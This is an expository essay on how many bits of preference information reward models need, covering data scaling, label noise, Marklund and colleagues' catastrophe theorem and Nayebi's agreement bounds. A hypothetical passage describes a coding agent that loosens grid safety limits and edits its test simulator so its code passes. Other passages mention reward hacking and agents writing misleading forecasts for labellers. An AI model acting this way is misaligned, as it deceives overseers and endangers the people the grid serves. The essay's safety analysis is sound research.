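Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, tested how much reward models with 350 million to 7 billion weights improved with more data, using four public datasets of 30,000 to 200,000 pairs. Accuracy on new pairs from the same dataset usually rose a little each time the training data doubled. The largest gains, from a dataset about safety, averaged 2.4 to 4.7% per doubling, depending on the model. On RewardBench, a more general test, extra data often made no difference and sometimes lowered scores. Ten thousand pairs were enough for many of its tasks, and training on 10,000 pairs from the safety dataset gave better results than training on 140,000 from an older dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness.

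Returns also diminish in theory. Under the scaling law that Aouad and colleagues propose, doubling the number of comparisons from 300,000 to 600,000 would raise the attainable reward by about 3%, provided the limit on how far the model may move from its starting point also rises. They recommend raising that limit with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

Shen and colleagues also reversed labels at random and concluded that accuracy holds up until 30 to 40% of the labels are wrong. That is a generous reading of their results, since with 30% reversed the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. The loss of information is far greater. If the original labels had a flip rate of 16%, reversing a random 30% of them raises it to 36%, and the capacity of a label falls from 0.36 bits to 0.05.

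Accuracy holds up despite the noise because it depends only on which answer scores higher, and a large dataset has more labels than it needs to determine that. But as the noise increased, the models' predicted probabilities moved towards 50%, so they still tended to pick the right answer but with much smaller leads. Accuracy is therefore not enough to judge a reward model for a project that needs the size of those leads.

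The same study tested whether pairs of dissimilar answers are more informative. At equal dataset sizes, pairs with clearly different texts helped the smallest model but made little difference to the larger ones. The difference between texts is only a rough proxy for how much a learner can learn about the objective from a pair, because that depends on what the learner already expects.

Noise also limits the cheapest source of labels, the users of a chatbot who occasionally see two answers and click on one. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose taking the two answers from models of different quality. Careful users will choose the stronger model more often, while careless ones will split evenly. In their formula, the chance that a user picks the stronger model is

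½ + η(μ − ½),

where μ is its win rate among careful people and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. As with attention and reward in ordinary comparisons, the clicks cannot determine both numbers, so the company has to estimate μ separately, for instance from a few dozen expert labels.

Even then, judging one user takes many clicks. Suppose μ is 70% and a user is equally likely to be fully attentive or fully careless. Each click gives 0.03 bits of information about which type the user is, so classifying users with a 5% chance of error takes at least 24 clicks from each.

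### Written principles

A written instruction can carry far more information than a click. A sentence of 20 words, each drawn from 1,000 equally likely options, would carry 199 bits. Real sentences carry fewer because their words are more predictable, but one instruction such as "never recommend a dose without asking about other medicines" may still replace a great many comparisons. This works only because the model learned what the words mean during pretraining.

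Many projects already collect such text. In Community Alignment, 44% of the choices come with written reasons, and the HelpSteer3-Preference annotators justified each rating in 10 to 50 words. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), annotators choose which of two answers they prefer and mark whether each answer leaks sensitive information and whether it omits something the task needs. Those five two-way labels carry up to 5 bits. The annotators then describe the leaks and omissions and explain their preference. The researchers tried giving these notes to a model as it scored new answers to the same prompt, and also trained a reward model on the notes so that it could score answers without them.

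Written instructions can carry more information than a few choices between answers, but they don't necessarily give a better result. Shenfeld and colleagues compared the two using data from PRISM, a large international preference study whose participants wrote instructions for a chatbot and also chose between answers. Answers that followed the written instructions beat ordinary ones 61.9% of the time. Fitting weights to five choices raised this to 76.7%, and ten choices raised it to 80.2%. Five choices carry at most 5 bits. People may leave out preferences that they take for granted, and their instructions may concern things that rarely come up. The comparison also favoured the choices, because the method picked informative questions and relied on base functions already fitted to this kind of user. Language models supplied the extra preference data and judged the results, so real participants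 might have rated their own instructions more highly.

By the data-processing inequality, written rules that a model learns from labels contain nothing about the experts' wishes beyond what the labels and pretraining supplied, whereas a principle that an expert writes down can add something new. In the research-report project, a model learned from the experts' choices to write a scoring guide for each question. Its guides picked the preferred report in 65.68% of new pairs, compared with the experts' own agreement rate of 71.4%. The gap is wider in bits than in percentage points. If all pairs are equally predictable, a success rate of 65.68% is worth 0.07 bits per pair, about half the 0.14 bits for 71.4%.

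## Judge what a shortage of information puts at risk

If the labels supply fewer bits than a project needs, the learned reward function R̂ will differ from the intended objective R somewhere. The harm depends on how hard the system optimises R̂. A chatbot that ranks two draft replies slightly wrongly does little harm. But Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a highly capable agent that maximises R̂ will cause a catastrophe unless R̂ contains an enormous number of bits about R.

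### Two kinds of ignorance

In their setting, R gives every possible outcome a reward between −1 and 1. An outcome is a whole course of events, such as everything a coding agent at an electricity company will observe. They call the objective *consequentialist* because the reward depends only on the outcome, not on how the agent brought it about. The designer must choose R̂ and give it to the agent without knowing what the environment will allow. R̂ may come from labels, handwritten code or both. The agent then learns how its environment works and follows the policy with the highest expected R̂.

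The definition of catastrophe compares two kinds of ignorance. An agent could choose its policy with no information about either R or the environment. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by a random neural network would fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The best expected reward from such a policy is V₀, the *contemporary value*. Alternatively, an agent could know the environment perfectly but maximise a reward function unrelated to R. Such a robot, if superintelligent, might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. The best expected true reward in this case is V̄, the *primordial value*, and σ̄ is the standard deviation of that reward.

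Marklund and colleagues consider situations where V̄ and σ̄ are close to zero and V₀ is much higher. The designer picks a safety threshold V† between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀, and an expected true reward below V† counts as catastrophic. The danger therefore comes from the agent's competence. Suppose an electricity company rewards its coding agent for preventing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that its code still passes. These changes may cause a catastrophic blackout. The company could forbid both tricks once it knew about them, but there may be far too many to list in advance.

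### The price of a safe objective

As noted earlier, if the designer describes R to the agent in a message of k binary digits, R̂ can share at most k bits of information with R. If the length of the message may vary with R, the length itself can convey something, and the average length must be at least

I(R;R̂) − log₂(I(R;R̂) + 1) − log₂ e.

For a million bits of information, this saves only about 21 digits.

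The main theorem gives a minimum for I(R;R̂). The *attainability* of an outcome is the highest probability with which an agent that knows the environment can bring it about, averaged over the environments that are possible. Let p be the largest attainability of any outcome. If the agent's expected true reward is at least V†, then

I(R;R̂) ≥ (1/p) × KL(V†, V̄ + σ̄/2),

where

KL(v, b) = v log₂(v/b) + (1 − v) log₂[(1 − v)/(1 − b)]

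is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities v and b. The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, and that what the agent can attain is independent of R.

Take a threshold of 0.5, a baseline V̄ + σ̄/2 of 0.01 and an attainability of one in a million. The divergence is

0.5 log₂(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.99) = 2.33 bits,

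so a safe R̂ must contain at least 2.33 million bits about R. That takes at least 2.33 million perfect comparisons, or more than 6 million at the error rates typical of RLHF. It is also about five times the most that the choices in Community Alignment could hold.

The attainability accounts for nearly all of this. Lowering the baseline a hundredfold, to 0.0001, raises the minimum only to 5.6 million bits, whereas raising the attainability to one in ten reduces the minimum to 23 bits.

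### Why the bits multiply

Marklund and colleagues first prove a simple case that shows where the factor of 1/p comes from. Each outcome is either safe, with a reward of 1, or unsafe, with a reward of 0. Suppose each outcome independently has a 1% chance of being safe and a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. Equivalently, we can deal the outcomes at random into a million groups, draw one group at random, and count only its outcomes as attainable.

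1. The designer fixes R̂ before the draw. Whichever group comes up, the agent picks the outcome in it that R̂ ranks highest. R̂ therefore contains a million picks, one for each group.
2. A blind pick is safe 1% of the time. If the pick for group i is safe with probability vᵢ, R̂ must contain at least KL(vᵢ, 0.01) bits about the rewards in that group. This follows from the data-processing inequality, applied to the divergence between the actual pick and a blind one.
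3. The rewards in different groups are independent, so the bits for all the groups add up.
4. The agent's expected reward is the average of the vᵢ. Because the divergence is a convex function, a given average costs least when every vᵢ is the same. An average of 0.5 therefore takes at least 1,000,000 × KL(0.5, 0.01), or 2.33 million bits.

Making every pick safe would take log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits per group. R̂ is in effect a contingency plan, with a separate entry for each situation the agent might face.

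The general proof also covers random environments and negative rewards. It replaces negative rewards with zero. This can raise the average reward of a blind pick to at most V̄ + σ̄/2, which is why σ̄ appears in the theorem.

### When rewards are related

The assumption that rewards are independent is the least realistic, because it means the learner can infer nothing about one outcome from a label on another. A person who dislikes blackouts would have to label each possible blackout as bad separately. If the reward is instead a weighted sum of ten known features, 66 bits can specify it to one part in a hundred, however many outcomes there are.

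Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version, in which outcomes are grouped into known cells. Outcomes in the same cell have the same reward, and different cells have independent rewards. The formula stays the same, except that p is now the largest attainability of any cell. They argue that grouping outcomes hardly helps. If the environment has no randomness and similar outcomes are equally attainable, the agent can reach either every outcome in a cell or none of them. A cell is then no easier to reach than a single outcome.

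The size of the minimum depends mostly on that assumption. Suppose instead that each outcome in a cell has its own independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. A cell of ten million outcomes then contains at least one attainable outcome 99.995% of the time, and the minimum falls from 2.33 million bits to 2.33 bits. Real cells presumably lie somewhere between these extremes. But "the power stays on and nobody tampers with the sensors" can happen in countless ways, and a capable agent could nearly always bring about one of them. The case against generalisation is therefore much weaker than the theorem. Marklund and colleagues call their cells an extreme form of generalisation and leave a fuller treatment to later work.

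The same doubt applies to their estimate for the coding agent. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that the contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. Describing one exact course of events could take that much, but the designer only has to separate good courses from bad ones. Finding a safe outcome takes terabytes of information only if almost every possible outcome is worthless, which would be true if most of them were logs full of random characters. A pretrained model can already tell such logs from those of a working power grid.

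The theorem also assumes that what the agent can attain is independent of R. In reality, people have shaped the world to suit themselves. An agent that finds handrails on staircases and fire exits in theatres could infer that people dislike falling and burning, so the designer would not have to supply those bits.

### Asking after the environment is known

In the simple case, the factor of a million arises because the designer fixes R̂ in advance. Once the draw has happened, only one group matters, and the minimum is 2.33 bits. Ordinary comparisons are less efficient but can also suffice. The agent could repeatedly ask a labeller to compare a new attainable outcome with the best one so far. After 68 error-free comparisons, the labeller would have seen 69 outcomes, and the winner would have an even chance of being safe.

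Marklund and colleagues suggest that an agent could learn preferences while acting from the designer's feedback on its actions, by asking about outcomes it is unsure of, or from the environment. They have not yet shown when these methods prevent a catastrophe. Feedback on an action may come too late if the damage is permanent. Asking beforehand avoids that problem, but people then have to judge an outcome from a description that the agent may have written. A forecast that omits a blackout can mislead a labeller in the same way as a log with the error messages removed.

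### A little optimisation

The last premise is that the agent maximises R̂ without restraint. Marklund and colleagues also study an agent that starts by choosing at random among the best uninformed policies and then moves only part of the way towards maximising R̂. It chooses policy π with a probability proportional to

P₀(π) exp(λ f(π)),

where P₀ gives equal probability to all the best uninformed policies and f(π) is the expected R̂ under π. The number λ is the optimisation pressure. At λ = 0 the agent ignores R̂, and as λ grows it increasingly favours policies that score well.

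Under a result called *Goldilocks' Law*, any positive number of bits can be useful at the right pressure. However few bits the designer can send, some R̂ within that limit and some pressure λ above zero give a higher expected true reward than V₀. The only condition is that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in true reward.

The proof sets R̂ = ηR + noise, with the noise independent of R. The designer can make the information about R as small as they like by shrinking η. As λ rises from zero, the expected true reward increases at η times the average variance in true reward among the starting policies. The noise has no effect at first because it favours good and bad policies equally. The gain may be tiny, though, and the theorem does not specify which λ a developer should use.

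Developers restrain optimisation by penalising a language model for moving away from its pretrained version, or by stopping training early. A reward model trained on too few bits of feedback can therefore still improve a system, as has happened with RLHF. The restraint also limits how much good the system can do, so developers face pressure to relax it as reward models improve. It is also unclear whether a system that no longer learns after training might still behave as if it were maximising an objective.

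### Agreement among many people and systems

Marklund and colleagues consider a single designer, while Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, asks how long it takes people and AI systems to agree. The bounds below are from the version published as *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026).

There are M objectives and N agents, some human and some artificial. Each objective gives a value between 0 and 1 to every state in a set of D possible states. The agents may start with different priors and different knowledge about which state is the true one. They exchange messages and update their beliefs until, for every objective, any two of them have expected values within ε of each other, with probability above 1 − δ. In the worst case, this takes at least on the order of

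M N² log₂(1/ε)

bits, however the agents communicate and however much computing power they have.

The logarithm is how many bits it usually takes to specify a number to within ε. The condition covers every pair of agents, including pairs of AI systems, and the number of pairs grows like N². With 100 objectives, ten agents and a tolerance of 0.01, the formula gives about 66,000 bits, ignoring the constant factor. That total doubles if the number of objectives doubles and quadruples if the number of agents does.

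Nayebi proves a much higher bound for a narrower class of methods. Suppose each bit of a message can change the relative likelihood of two states by at most a fixed factor, and the agents first construct a common prior in a particular way. With some further conditions on what they know at the start, the worst case is at least on the order of

M N² [Dν + log₂(1/ε)],

where ν measures how far apart the priors are. With a million states and ν = 0.1, the same 100 objectives and ten agents would need about a billion bits. Agreement is always possible, though. Perfectly rational agents can reach it with a number of messages at most proportional to

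MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²).

Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable, and proposes agreeing on a small set of values and concentrating oversight on the situations where mistakes would be most dangerous. The advice is sensible, but the conclusion depends on how large M and D are. The first bound rises only in proportion to M, and existing preference datasets can hold well over 66,000 bits. The number of bits required becomes hopelessly large if people need a separate objective for every state of the world, but the theorem does not show that they do.

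These are also worst-case results, for functions and priors chosen to make agreement hard. Nayebi assumes rational agents and perfect communication, on the grounds that real agents will find agreement harder still. Real agents may also find it easier in one respect, because people share much of their outlook, and language models learn from what people have written. Even when all N agents agree on an estimate, it can be wrong.

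In one of Nayebi's examples, two agents with limited computing power discuss one objective, starting from a common prior and accepting a tolerance of ½. The formula for their running time gives a number with about 19 trillion digits. This is a weak upper bound for one method, and the agents may need far less time. A separate lower bound shows that agents can need very many samples when they have to find a rare state on which their priors differ. If the difference between the priors is as small as e⁻ᴰ, the number of samples grows exponentially with D. Nayebi infers that reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in its reward function, is inevitable in large state spaces. The proof supports the narrower claim that no feasible amount of sampling will catch every rare problem.

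### Are human values complex?

Both sets of bounds grow with the number of separate facts that an objective contains, so the argument depends on how many such facts human values involve. Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an encyclopedia article on AI alignment, argues that there are a great many. It cites the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people value for their own sake, including knowledge, beauty, friendship and freedom. These do not seem to reduce to one another. For example, freedom does not seem to matter only because it makes people happy, since a powerful system that maximised happiness alone could fill the world with brains set to maximum happiness and leave out freedom altogether.

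Even one item on the list may hide many details. The article imagines teaching an AI system what worthwhile happiness is. The system first proposes a universe full of tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After correction, it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a person in a simulated world. The teacher explains that relationships have to be real, and the system asks what makes a relationship good. Each answer adds something the system could not have inferred from the earlier ones.

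Arbital adds that values are probably *incompressible*, meaning no short rule generates them, because hardly any 1,000-byte strings can be shortened by even ten bytes. That is true of strings picked at random, but ordinary texts and photographs compress well, and human values may too.

The third claim is that values are *fragile*. If a full specification takes 1,000 bytes, a system with 950 of them might produce none of the value instead of 95%. For example, it might get everything about a good life right except that someone has to be conscious to experience it. In rate–distortion terms, accepting a slightly worse objective would then save very few bits, because the harm rises so steeply as bits are removed. How steeply it rises also depends on how hard the system optimises. A system that makes small changes to ordinary life is unlikely to eliminate consciousness, even if its objective leaves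 it out.

A thousand bytes is only 8,000 bits, which is few by the standards of preference datasets. The article's stronger point is that the labels may lack some of the bits needed. If 50 of the bytes never affect an answer, they leave 400 bits of residual entropy. For example, no labeller compares a happy person with an equally cheerful but unconscious machine, because nobody thinks to ask for that comparison.

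The opposing view is that people and language models already share most of the relevant concepts, so labels need to provide little information. *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings* (2023) gives some early evidence for this. It used an OpenAI model that turns a text into a long list of numbers, and projected each list onto one direction to get a single number. Using only that number, the method scored 73.7% on a test of judgements about wellbeing, almost the same as the 74.6% scored by an older model trained on the test's entire training set. Someone still has to say which end of the direction is better, but in principle that takes only 1 bit.

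The direction means something only inside a model that has already learned a great deal about people from text, so the result does not make wellbeing a 1-bit concept. The direction also gave the wrong answer about a quarter of the time. Still, the result fits the earlier evidence that pretraining can replace many labels.

*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* goes further, arguing that specifying human values has turned out to be easier than some researchers expected, because GPT-4 followed human directions and kept within moral constraints fairly well. Those researchers had not denied that AI systems would understand human values, but the essay's claim goes beyond understanding. Models have become far more capable since GPT-4, so the evidence for shared concepts is now stronger. But that evidence mostly concerns situations that people already write about, whereas the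 argument for fragility concerns outcomes that only a much more powerful optimiser would reach.

The theorem of Marklund and colleagues counts bits about R wherever they come from, so it is compatible with shared concepts. The message in their theorem can include all of the pretraining text. Collecting 2.33 million bits through comparisons would be very expensive, but they fit in a 291-kilobyte file, smaller than many novels. If the relevant facts about human values are in the books and conversations a model has read, the number of bits needed may not be the obstacle.

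The difficulty may instead be getting bits that are about values. A camera pointed at a busy street records a great deal of information that depends on what people want, and a perfect physical model of a person would contain all the information about that person's values. Neither separates those values from habit, error or circumstance. A channel's capacity limits how much a receiver can learn from a message, but a receiver who doesn't know the language may learn nothing.

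The same problem can arise inside a pretrained model. Suppose the model has learned 16 concepts that resemble human values, such as what people approve of when asked, what they would approve of if they knew all the facts, and what a typical internet writer calls good. Picking out the right one takes at most 4 bits. But if all 16 agree on every pair that the labellers see, even a million labels will not help identify it. Four well-chosen comparisons might be enough if the team can find pairs on which the concepts disagree and people whose answers reflect the right one.
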